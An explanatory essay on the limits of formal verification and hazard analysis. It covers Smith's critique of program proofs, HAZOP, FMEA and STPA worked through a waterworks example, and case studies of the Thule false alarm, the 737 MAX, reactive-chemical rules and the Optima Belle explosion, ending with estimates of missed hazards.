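# Who chooses what gets verified: the human judgment behind formal safety guarantees

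## What a formal guarantee covers and what it leaves to judgment

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a machine, to show that a model of a computer system meets a written specification. Computer scientists worked out the basic methods in the 1960s and tried them on very small programs. Engineers have since applied them to compilers, operating systems, processors and aircraft controls, and some researchers hope for similar guarantees about artificial intelligence. Unlike testing, which samples a program's behaviour, a proof covers every input, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. People decide which dangers a system has to be safe from and how to define them precisely.

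On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported what looked like a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had detected the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war, Smith (1985) used the episode to ask what a proof of the system's software would have been worth, though nobody had attempted one. According to Smith, common sense prevailed because the people who conferred about the alarm knew that international tension was fairly low, that the equipment was new and that Khrushchev was in New York.

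Official histories confirm the date, the place and the moon, but give a different reason for the calm. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the Air Defense Command, reports that the moon set off alarm level five, the highest then in use, days after the station had begun work. Staff at NORAD, the air defence command in Colorado, treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report the same in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. A Time article from the period, *Reaching for the Moon*, instead describes a "frantic flap" across the continent and bombers waiting on the runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, found the same split between calm and panic in the sources he consulted. Smith's facts came from a later book that drew on newspaper stories, and Ray's came largely from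 the contractor's final report, so the mood in the command centre remains uncertain, although the cause of the alarm is clear.

The designers had thought about false alarms. The Air Force requirement of November 1957, as Ray summarises it, called for a network that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The plans also included a tracking radar to reduce false alarms, but money was short and Thule opened without one. Ray's summary does not mention the moon, and Wright says no one had considered that problem during the design. Radar measures distance by the delay between pulse and echo. Thule's search radar had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, which corresponds to a delay of about three hundredths of a second. The lunar echo took 2.6 seconds and, by Time's account, looked on the screen exactly like an echo from a much nearer missile.

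### The basic terms, at a road crossing

Suppose a computer controls the traffic lights where two roads cross. A *loss* is an outcome that people want to avoid, here a death or an injury. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. The engineers list one hazard, which is that both roads have a green light at the same time. This state is a hazard rather than a loss because it might hurt nobody, for example at three in the morning.

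They then turn the hazard into a *property*, a precise statement about the system's behaviour that someone can prove or refute. Here the property is that the two roads never show green at the same time. The system's *specification* is the full set of properties they check it against, which in this case is just this one.

*Verification* is the proof that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. Each light can be green, amber or red, which gives nine combinations, and the controller cycles through four of them: green and red, amber and red, red and green, and red and amber. It starts in one of these four, and every step leads from one of them to another. By induction, it never leaves them, and none of them has both lights green.

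Suppose a proof shows that the traffic lights at a crossing never give both roads green at the same time, but nobody thought to check the amber phase. A technician has set it to one second, after which the other road turns green. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, whose driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 46 metres to stop. If the car is 30 metres from the line when the amber appears, it cannot stop in time. It reaches the line a little over two seconds later, when the crossing traffic has had a green light for more than a second. The proof is still valid, because it covers only whether both roads show green at once.

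In *validation*, people judge, outside the proof, whether the specification captures what they need. A traffic engineer who read the single property and asked about the amber would be doing this. An *assumption* is an unproved claim about the world, the hardware or the users that the proof relies on, such as that a lamp lights up only when the computer sends it a signal.

### What a program proof establishes

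The trouble with the amber comes from a difference in subject. The property concerns lamps, and the danger concerns cars. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made this difference the basis of a general scheme in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper whose lesson, according to Zave, is that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, meaning the world around the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement, one that a programmer can implement without knowing anything further about that world. Between the two stand the domain assumptions, which describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. With W for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the scheme is

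W, S ⊢ R

or in words: from W and S together, R follows. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach a "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" to software students.

At the crossing, R might be that cars from the two roads are never in the junction at the same time. Let S be the property already proved, and let W contain the assumption that drivers stop at a red light whenever they can. R does not follow from S and W, and the car 30 metres from the line is the counterexample. To repair the argument, the engineers have to add to S an amber phase of at least four seconds, followed by a pause in which both roads show red. They also have to add to W that nobody exceeds 50 kilometres an hour, that drivers who can stop at amber do so, and that every car which has entered the junction clears it during the pause. R then follows. The engineers can find the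 gap by trying to derive a requirement about the road, but could not see it in the statement about lamps.

A program proof establishes a different step, that the program does what S prescribes when it runs on a working machine. Engineers can sometimes also prove the step from W and S to R, if they have written all three in a formal language. But neither proof gives a reason to believe W, and neither shows that R is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that matters. The requirement above, for example, leaves out pedestrians, and a controller that showed red to both roads forever would satisfy it. There are also general arguments that no proof could establish this kind of completeness.

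Smith therefore wanted his colleagues to stop using the word "correctness". He argued that they prove the "relative consistency" of two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, which people write using the same simplified model of the world. Logicians have an exact theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but Smith complained that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. He thought that systems commonly fail because the two don't match.

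The same complaint has returned in the debate about AI. Under a proposal known as "guaranteed safe AI", developers would write a world model, which states their assumptions about the world, and a safety specification, then use a verifier to prove an AI system safe relative to both. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, objected that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what they are worried about and why it would or would not happen. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but objects to overclaiming what it can do. His objection seems right about the guarantee itself, but it may understate the value of writing the assumptions down, since critics can then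 dispute them and engineers can monitor some of them while the system runs.

### Four places where a verified system can still fail

Smith's paper gives an example of an *unlisted hazard*, one missing from the list the checks are based on. He imagines a contract for a refrigerator that has to stay between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, draw no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet every clause with a machine that throws projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. Buyers don't rule out such things in contracts because they rely on the supplier's common sense, which a program doesn't have.

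A *wrongly stated property* is a different mistake, in which somebody has considered a requirement but specified it incorrectly. Smith asks for a program that splits a number C into factors, and specifies that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, runs it on 14 and gets 1 and 14, which satisfy the property, as 1 and C always will. If the programmer then rules out 1 as a factor, the program can return −1 and −14. The programmer's intent was clear from the start, but two careful attempts to specify it failed.

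A *false assumption* about the world can cause a failure even when the list and the wording are both fine. Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across a junction when the cross-light turned green, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles. Similarly, some lights rely on metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger them. Assumptions about hardware can also be false. In June 1980 a failed 46-cent chip put stray 2s into NORAD messages that normally gave the number of missiles launched as 000, and bomber crews started their engines. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) records that the Pentagon also blamed the design of the message.

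Finally, there can be a *fault in the checker or in the software the proof relies on*. A proof about a program's source text holds for the running machine only if the compiler, which translates the text into instructions, works correctly, and often the operating system must too. An error in either can turn both lights green even if the controller's source text is flawless. An error in the proof checker can let a false theorem through. Researchers have found bugs in and around verified programs, including some of this sort.

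It matters which of the four has happened because they need very different repairs. More careful proof tools help with a faulty checker but not with the refrigerator. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, has written that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements (egdaylight quotes her column alongside Smith's paper). If that is even roughly true, most of the danger comes from requirements that people omitted or stated badly.

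### Unforeseen routes and unlisted hazards

People choose which properties to verify, and the checking covers only what they anticipated. The proof doesn't justify that choice, so they have to defend it on other grounds.

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) disputed the claim about choice, arguing that Smith had drawn far too broad a lesson. He divided a computer system into requirements, hardware, and the "middleware" between them, which includes the software and much of the hardware design. Each has its own test of correctness. Proof applies to middleware. Hardware can fail physically, but engineers can allow for this by proving that either the hardware has failed or the system behaves as it should. Ladkin found no comparable method for requirements, which he called "the logical weak point". But he denied that every specification rests on a simplified model. The requirement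 for computing a greatest common divisor, for example, is purely mathematical, and one can establish that it is the right one.

That exception looks narrow. Smith's factoring program was also pure mathematics, yet its specification had to be corrected twice. Ladkin accepted that, for systems such as missile warning, nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the system does what its users intend.

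A proof covers every route to a listed hazard, including routes nobody foresaw, but it doesn't protect against a hazard nobody listed. Suppose the crossing controller has four modes, such as day, night, ambulance override and restart after a power cut, and ten on-off inputs from buttons and detectors. Over twenty steps, the inputs can arrive in 2²⁰⁰ different sequences, a 61-digit number, of which testers might try a few thousand. A proof by induction has to check only single steps, which come to 36,864 cases (nine combinations of lights × four modes × 1,024 input settings). If an ambulance signal that arrives just as the power returns would turn both lights green, the proof fails at that case, even though nobody had imagined it. Pedestrians are no safer than before, because the danger to them is still not listed.

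"Every route" means every route that the model allows. The designers at Thule knew that the system might report an attack when there was none, but the moon was a new route to that hazard. Suppose they had tried to prove that the system never raises an alarm without a missile. If they had assumed that echoes come only from missiles, meteors and the atmosphere, the proof might have succeeded, and the moon would still have set off the alarm. The proof would have failed if they had allowed for any echo, and they would then have had to ask what else could send one back.

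The engineers learned from experience what else could set off false alarms. Ray reports that after the moon, the causes were vehicles near the reflectors and signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, and then satellites and their fragments. The engineers fitted suppression kits to the vehicles, moved the generators into screened rooms and, in July 1961, installed a modification to deal with the satellites.

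## How engineers draw up a hazard list, and how the list fails

The engineers at Thule identified the moon, the vehicles and the satellites as hazards only after each had caused a false alarm. To find hazards before they cause harm, engineers use structured methods in which a team asks a fixed set of questions about every part of a design. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) dates the systematic use of two of these methods, HAZOP and FMEA, to the late 1960s. Nancy Leveson, an accident researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later developed a third, STPA.

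A small waterworks shows how they differ. A well pump sends 100 cubic metres of water an hour through a main to a town's reservoir. A dosing pump adds sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach, from a tank through a non-return valve. The target is 1 milligram of chlorine per litre of water, or 100 grams an hour. A litre of the bleach contains 100 grams of chlorine, so the dosing pump has to deliver one litre an hour. A sensor further along the main measures the chlorine, and a controller speeds the dosing pump up when the reading is low and slows it down when it is high.

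### HAZOP: guide words applied to each flow

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people from several disciplines, with an independent leader, go through the detailed drawings of the plant. They divide it into sections, write down what the designers intend to happen in each, and combine that intention with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to produce possible deviations. For each deviation they look for causes, consequences and existing protection.

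Suppose the team starts with the line from the bleach tank to the main, which is meant to carry one litre of hypochlorite an hour.

| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No bleach flows | Empty tank, air in the pump | Germs survive in the water |
| More | Too much flows | Pressure in the main drops and bleach siphons through the pump | Overdose |
| Less | Too little chlorine arrives | Bleach loses strength in storage | Weak disinfection |
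| Reverse | Water flows back to the tank | Dosing pump stops and the non-return valve leaks | Diluted bleach, overflowing tank |
| Other than | Something else is in the line | A driver unloads acid into the bleach tank | Chlorine gas at the plant |

The team has to use judgment in every column. Old bleach appears under "less" only if somebody applies the word to the strength of the solution as well as its volume. "Other than" could mean almost anything, and the acid comes up only if someone knows that the site also takes deliveries of acid, or has heard of such an accident elsewhere. The team then judges whether the cause is credible and whether the existing protection is good enough. Before the team considers the first guide word, the leader has already decided where each section begins and ends.

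Rushton, Gowers and colleagues write in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that the method's high level of completeness is attractive, but that achieving it "depends critically" on the skill of the leader and the team. A team can consider the right deviation and still overlook a cause or a consequence. The same accident often comes up under several guide words, which gives the team a second chance to notice it, but the repetition also makes the meetings tedious, and people suggest fewer ideas when they are bored.

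Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that most had altered the industry's standard guidelines in their own way. Some recorded every guide word, while others recorded only the deviations that led to an action. With the second kind of record, a later reader can't tell whether the team dismissed a hazard or never thought of it. The companies also differed in how they handled start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which the researchers thought were probably more dangerous than normal running. The researchers chose the companies to show a range of practice, so the survey doesn't show how common each habit was.

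### FMEA: failures traced upward from each component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The team lists every component and every way it can fail, then traces the effects of each failure on neighbouring equipment, then on the whole system, and finally on people.

One row of the worksheet would be the chlorine sensor, with the failure "reads zero". The controller responds by running the dosing pump at its maximum, say ten litres an hour. The water then contains 10 milligrams of chlorine per litre, twice the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5. The alarm makes matters worse by indicating too little chlorine when there is too much. Another row would be the non-return valve, with the failure "stuck open". The HAZOP team may have counted that valve as protection against reverse flow and moved on, but an FMEA team has to ask what happens if the valve has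 failed, perhaps months earlier and unnoticed.

The team must judge which failure modes to include and how far up the system to trace their effects. Many teams also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. Suppose the sensor failure gets 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, because the alarm is misleading. The product is 168. If the team trusts the operator to notice the smell and lowers the 7 to a 3, the product is 72. In a company that acts only on scores above 100, whether anybody fits a second sensor depends on this one opinion.

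An FMEA team would probably miss the acid delivery. The tank, hose and valves all work correctly while the driver fills the tank with the wrong chemical, so the team has no failed component to start from.

### STPA: unsafe control in a system that works

Leveson designed STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, for accidents that can happen even when every component works as specified. The handbook she and John Thomas published in 2018 divides the method into four steps.

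The team first lists losses and hazards. At the waterworks, the loss might be that people who drink the water fall ill, and the hazards might be that the water contains too little or too much chlorine when it reaches them. Next the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The operator sets a target, the controller sets the speed of the dosing pump, and the sensor sends readings to both. A separate level switch in the reservoir starts and stops the well pump.

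In the third step, the team takes each command and looks for ways it could be unsafe. The handbook lists four: the controller doesn't give the command when the system needs it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the command "run the dosing pump", an example of the last is that the pump keeps running after the water has stopped.

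The fourth step is to work out how that could happen. When the reservoir is full, the level switch stops the well pump, as it should. The controller has no information about whether water is flowing, so it keeps dosing. The chlorine in the still water around the sensor gradually disappears, so the reading falls and the controller doses faster. Even at the normal speed, an hour of dosing puts 100 grams of chlorine into the main. If it spreads through one cubic metre of standing water, the concentration is 100 milligrams per litre, twenty times the guideline value. When the well pump restarts, it sends this water towards the town. One remedy is a flow switch that stops the dosing pump whenever water stops flowing through the main.

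An FMEA team could easily miss this hazard, since a well pump that stops when the reservoir is full hasn't failed. A HAZOP team might find it by applying "no" to the water in the main. But the obvious consequence of no flow is that the reservoir gets no water, which is harmless when it is full, so the team would also have to consider what the dosing line is doing then.

The STPA team would miss the acid because the loss it listed was illness among people who drink the water, while chlorine gas injures the driver and the neighbours. To catch it, someone would have had to list those injuries as a loss at the start and include the delivery driver in the control structure. The choice of losses is the most important judgment in STPA because every later step depends on it, and the method offers little help with that choice.

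An organisation can combine the methods, and the overlap will catch some omissions, but the hazard list will still depend on what the participants know and think of. Cameron and colleagues list the quality of human imagination among the remaining challenges for HAZOP and FMEA, along with repetitiveness and effort. Researchers have also tried to measure how much such studies leave out.

### A hazard on the list but graded too low: the 737 MAX

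Once a hazard is on the list, somebody has to grade how serious it is, and the grade usually determines how much further work the hazard gets. Boeing had listed the hazard behind two crashes of its 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

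In a functional hazard assessment, aircraft makers list the ways each function can go wrong and grade the effects. A significant increase in the crew's workload, for example, is a "major" effect, and the maker must show that it will occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in ten million hours for a "hazardous" effect and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which no single failure may cause. Boeing graded MCAS moving the tail without good reason as "major" in normal flight.

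The grade relied on an assumption about pilots, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in a safety recommendation report in September 2019. Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the controls, trim out the extra force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway tail. It tested this with pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate a sensor failure. In both accidents, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the crews received alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. They had to work out what MCAS was doing during these warnings, and the NTSB found that their responses didn't match Boeing's assumptions.

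Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing's process required an FMEA and a fault tree analysis only for effects graded "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A fault tree analysis works backward from an accident to its causes. This effect was graded "major", so the engineers didn't have to do either analysis. An FMEA row that began with "angle-of-attack sensor reads too high" would probably have listed the tail movement, the stick shaker and the alerts together as effects of one broken part.

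Boeing also changed MCAS after first assessing it. The system could originally move the tail by about 0.6 degrees at high speed. During flight testing Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same hazard grade. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. The KNKT found that if the pilots didn't correct it fully each time, the effects could accumulate until the pilots were no longer strong enough to hold the nose up. On Lion Air 610 the system activated more than twenty times. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

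Rushton and colleagues had noticed a similar difficulty offshore, where companies had to decide which modifications were big enough to need a HAZOP. They saw little evidence that the size of a modification matched the danger it could create.

Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, although they had a third pilot helping in the cockpit. The NTSB also objected that Ethiopia's final report on the second crash included too little about the crew's performance. But engineers assessing a hazard have to ask what happens when an ordinary crew responds slowly or wrongly. If the aircraft would crash, a rating of "major" is justified only if crews respond quickly and correctly nearly every time, and Boeing's simulator sessions had not shown that they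 would.

### A fixed list that decided what was examined: reactive chemicals

In the chemical industry, government lists determine some of the important choices about what to examine. After toxic gas leaked at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, the US Congress required two agencies to write rules to prevent similar disasters. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule to protect workers, and in 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued one to protect the public. Both rules require companies to study the hazards of certain processes and rely heavily on lists of chemicals to identify them.

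The lists cover *reactive hazards* poorly, meaning the danger that a chemical reaction gets out of control and releases heat or gas faster than the equipment can handle. Unlike toxicity, a substance's tendency to react violently can depend on the temperature, the quantity, impurities and what else it touches. OSHA took its reactive chemicals from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association publication that rated substances from 0 to 4 for instability. It included those rated 3 or 4, which account for 38 of the 137 entries on its list. EPA listed no reactive chemicals because it decided that it lacked the technical information to define a reactive substance.

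The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents but can't issue regulations. For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), it examined 167 serious reactive incidents that occurred in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA rules did not cover. OSHA's list alone covered the chemicals involved in 30 percent of the incidents and did not cover those in 50 percent, while the investigators couldn't tell for the remaining 20 percent.

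These shares show that companies could obey the rules in full without having to examine many of the processes that were killing people. They don't show that unlisted chemicals are more dangerous than listed ones, because industry uses far more unlisted ones. The shares also include incidents from before the rules existed, which the investigators checked against the later lists. The Board warned that its sample was too incomplete to support conclusions about rates or trends.

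The Board criticized the reliance on lists as well as the length of these two. The fire association had designed its ratings to help firefighters in an emergency. The ratings described how a substance behaves by itself, or with water, under normal storage conditions, and the source covered only 325 chemicals. About 60 percent of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that had no rating or a rating of 0, and only about 10 percent involved a 3 or a 4. Six labour unions had asked OSHA to add the chemicals rated 1 and 2, but the Board calculated that even with every chemical rated 1 to 4, the list would include fewer than half of the chemicals in the incidents.

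Two of the accidents illustrate the problem. In April 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey were blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 1 and 2. Water got in, probably through a mechanical failure, and the fire and explosion killed five employees. Neither ingredient was on OSHA's list. In June 1999, a supervisor at the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for the "pickle acid" that usually came on his shift. He sent the driver to the wrong tank, and the resulting gas killed the driver. Neither substance had a rating. More than a third of the 167 incidents involved incompatible substances coming together in this way, and such combinations are hard to identify from a list of single chemicals.

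The CSB recommended that the rules also cover combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process. It suggested objective criteria for deciding which processes to include, such as the heat of reaction, the release of toxic gas or a history of accidents. It also wanted every hazard analysis under the OSHA rule to address reactions explicitly.

Industry's main objection was cost. The Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute had told OSHA in 1996 that a broader rule would be much more expensive, especially for small businesses, and would bring little benefit. A list also lets a company tell quickly whether the rule applies to it, whereas criteria such as heat of reaction may require tests. And listing a chemical does not guarantee safety. Hydroxylamine, with a rating of 3, was on OSHA's list when it exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in February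 1999 and killed five people. The company knew of the hazard but evaluated it inadequately.

### Optima Belle: the right question and the wrong temperature

On December 8, 2020, a dryer exploded at Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer in West Virginia. The explosion killed one employee, scattered debris almost half a mile and caused an estimated $33.1 million of damage to the plant. Optima Belle had been removing water from about four tonnes of a chlorine-based disinfectant, sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, for another company, Clearon. Neither the OSHA rule nor the EPA rule covered the substance.

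The CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) describes the hazard analysis that Optima Belle carried out. One question on the worksheet was whether the team had evaluated the effects of abnormal temperatures. The team answered that the material would decompose above 200 degrees Celsius, and recorded no action. Clearon's documents gave a decomposition temperature of 240 to 250 degrees, and the steam could heat the dryer to only about 130, so the company considered overheating impossible. During the accident, the temperature began to rise out of control at about 83 degrees. Later tests showed that the reaction starts at about 81 degrees in a closed container.

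The team had also asked for a review of whether the dryer's relief valve could handle a self-sustaining decomposition. Two employees discussed it and signed the item off without doing any new calculations. The valve was 3 inches wide, and the CSB estimated that the dryer could have needed a 30-inch opening, which would have been impractical to install. Optima Belle also ran the first batch at full scale without having tried the process in a laboratory or pilot plant.

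The CSB named the gap in the rules as a contributing cause. If the rules had covered the substance, the companies would have had to collect information on its thermal stability, which the Board thought might have led to a better analysis. The Board's caution seems justified, because Optima Belle voluntarily did much of what the rules would have required. Its team listed the hazard but dismissed it because of a wrong figure, much as Boeing had relied on a wrong assumption about pilots. A legal duty to obtain the data could have exposed the error, but only if somebody had checked the supplier's figure.

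Eleven other accidents that the Board investigated between its 2002 study and the 2023 report also support its argument. They involved reactive chemicals that neither rule covered, and they killed 28 people. In the worst, ammonium nitrate exploded at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas in 2013, killing 15. In October 2016, sulfuric acid mixed with sodium hypochlorite at MGPI Processing in Kansas, and more than 140 people needed medical attention. The same hazard appears under "other than" in the waterworks example.

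### How the regulators responded

In their 1997 joint report on the Napp explosion, OSHA and EPA had themselves recommended that they review their lists with reactive chemicals in mind. OSHA put the subject on its agenda in May 2001 and withdrew it that December. By July 2023, according to the CSB, neither agency had changed its rule to cover more reactive chemicals, although the Board had repeated its recommendations four times.

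OSHA made more progress on a smaller request, which was to record reactive incidents in a way that lets it measure prevention. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* says that OSHA declined in November 2003, published a request for information on possible changes to its rule in December 2013, and has collected data on such incidents since 2014. The CSB closed this recommendation as acceptably met in October 2021. OSHA says it intends to use the data to support a future revision of the rule.

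J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that OSHA moved its work on revising the process safety rule to "long-term actions" in September 2025. The rule is still listed there in the next agenda, published on July 3, 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The law firm Orr & Reno says this means OSHA expects to take no new step on the rule within 12 months. In February 2026, EPA (2026) proposed to cut back parts of its own rule, including provisions on third-party audits, natural hazards and power loss, to avoid duplication and unnecessary burdens. The revisions it lists do not include wider coverage of reactive chemicals. EPA expects to publish the final version in late 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

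### Whether the hazards were obvious only in hindsight

These hazards may all look obvious only because we know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments published in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended judge that ending more likely than people who don't. An investigator who knows that the dryer exploded will naturally see warnings everywhere. To tell whether the hazards were obvious beforehand, we need evidence from before the accidents.

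The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reviewed 167 reactive chemical incidents and found that more than 90 percent involved hazards already described in literature available to the industry. It had information about causes for only 37 of the incidents, and just one of those involved a previously unknown hazard. Of those 37, 16 involved inadequate evaluation of hazards and nine involved inadequate identification. Computer programs and handbooks could have helped, but the companies the Board surveyed did not generally use them. However, 37 incidents is a small sample, and a small firm would not necessarily find a hazard described in a handbook.

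Documents relevant to the hazard existed before the accident at Optima Belle. Clearon had a 1989 paper with test data on the same substance but didn't pass it on, and the employee who compiled the information for Optima Belle was probably unaware of it. A competitor's safety data sheet warned that heating the substance above 80 degrees could start a self-sustaining decomposition. Clearon's bulletin said to store the material below 60 degrees but gave its decomposition temperature as 240 to 250 degrees, without explaining the gap.

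Boeing had warnings too. In its final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, a US House committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.

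The objection is partly right. Large companies produce many worried emails and odd test results, and investigators look for the ones that came before a crash. We don't know how many similar warnings at Boeing turned out to be harmless, so the email alone doesn't prove that a reasonable team would have changed the design. The unexplained gap between 60 and 240 degrees is stronger evidence, because both numbers were in the documents that Optima Belle used for its hazard analysis, and the company could have asked Clearon about the difference without knowing what would happen later.

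## How much hazard lists leave out

Nobody has a complete list of hazards, so researchers estimate how much a hazard list leaves out by comparing it with an expert's list, another team's list or a record of accidents. Suokas (1988) noted in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that critics often called safety analyses incomplete, although few people had tested the methods scientifically. Most of the existing measurements come from single projects or small groups of plants.

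### Lists checked against experts and accidents

In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, Carter and Smith (2006) examined method statements from three projects in the United Kingdom. A method statement tells workers how to do a job and which hazards to expect. At most 6.7 percent of the statements identified all the hazards they should have, based on current knowledge. The highest level of hazard identification was 89.9 percent on a nuclear project, 72.8 percent on a railway project and 66.5 percent on a project in both railway and general construction.

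A list can contain most of the hazards and still have little chance of being complete. If a job has 25 hazards, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the statement, the chance that all 25 appear is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent. The researchers could only count hazards they knew about, so any gap in their own knowledge would make the statements look more complete than they were.

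In his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas compared the results of HAZOP, the guide-word method, with those of other methods and with accident reports. Caseley, Guerra and Froome give his figures in *Measuring Hazard Identification*. HAZOP found 89 percent of the hazards identified in the experiment that were of a type it searches for (its "coverage"). It found 71 percent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports (its "validity").

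Suokas also had people analyse the same object independently. The analysts' score for finding hazards reached 100 percent in only one of three HAZOP studies. When he included the deviations and underlying conditions that could lead to accidents, the score fell as low as 50 percent. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many omissions to people searching more by rules of thumb than by working through every possibility.

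The results were worse when Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, started from actual incidents. They collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank, then judged which contributing causes four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified. By their estimate, the methods would have identified 55 percent of the causes overall, with 66 percent for physical causes, 49 percent for human ones and 33 percent for causes in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state were the hardest to identify. Suokas and Pyy judged the methods with the incident descriptions in front of them, so hindsight may have raised the scores.

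*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies that look back from an incident commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. The share of all hazards that analysts miss may be smaller, because companies take precautions against the hazards they list, which leaves the unlisted ones more likely to cause accidents. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards and its list contains 90 of them. If each listed hazard has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident over the plant's life, and each unlisted one has a 10 percent chance, the plant can expect 0.9 accidents from listed hazards and 1 from unlisted ones. More than half of its expected accidents would then come from the 10 hazards missing from the list.

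### Two contractors and one set of requirements

If two teams separately list the hazards in the same system, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have tags.

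Let N be the unknown number of hazards, N₁ and N₂ the numbers that the two teams found, and N₁₂ the number that both found. The second team found a fraction N₂/N of all the hazards. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the second team should have found about the same fraction of the first team's hazards. That fraction is N₁₂/N₁. Setting N₂/N equal to N₁₂/N₁ gives

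N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

Together the teams found N₁ + N₂ − N₁₂ different hazards. Subtracting this from N gives the estimated number that both missed, which simplifies to (N₁ − N₁₂) × (N₂ − N₁₂) / N₁₂. For example, if lists of 20 and 30 hazards share 15, the estimated total is 40. The teams found 35, so an estimated five were missed by both.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on a project for the UK Ministry of Defence in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, and the other spent 350. An independent safety auditor matched the two hazard lists halfway through this phase of the project. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier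 results, matched them again at the end.

| | Mid-point | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number both missed | 11.5 | 0.9 |

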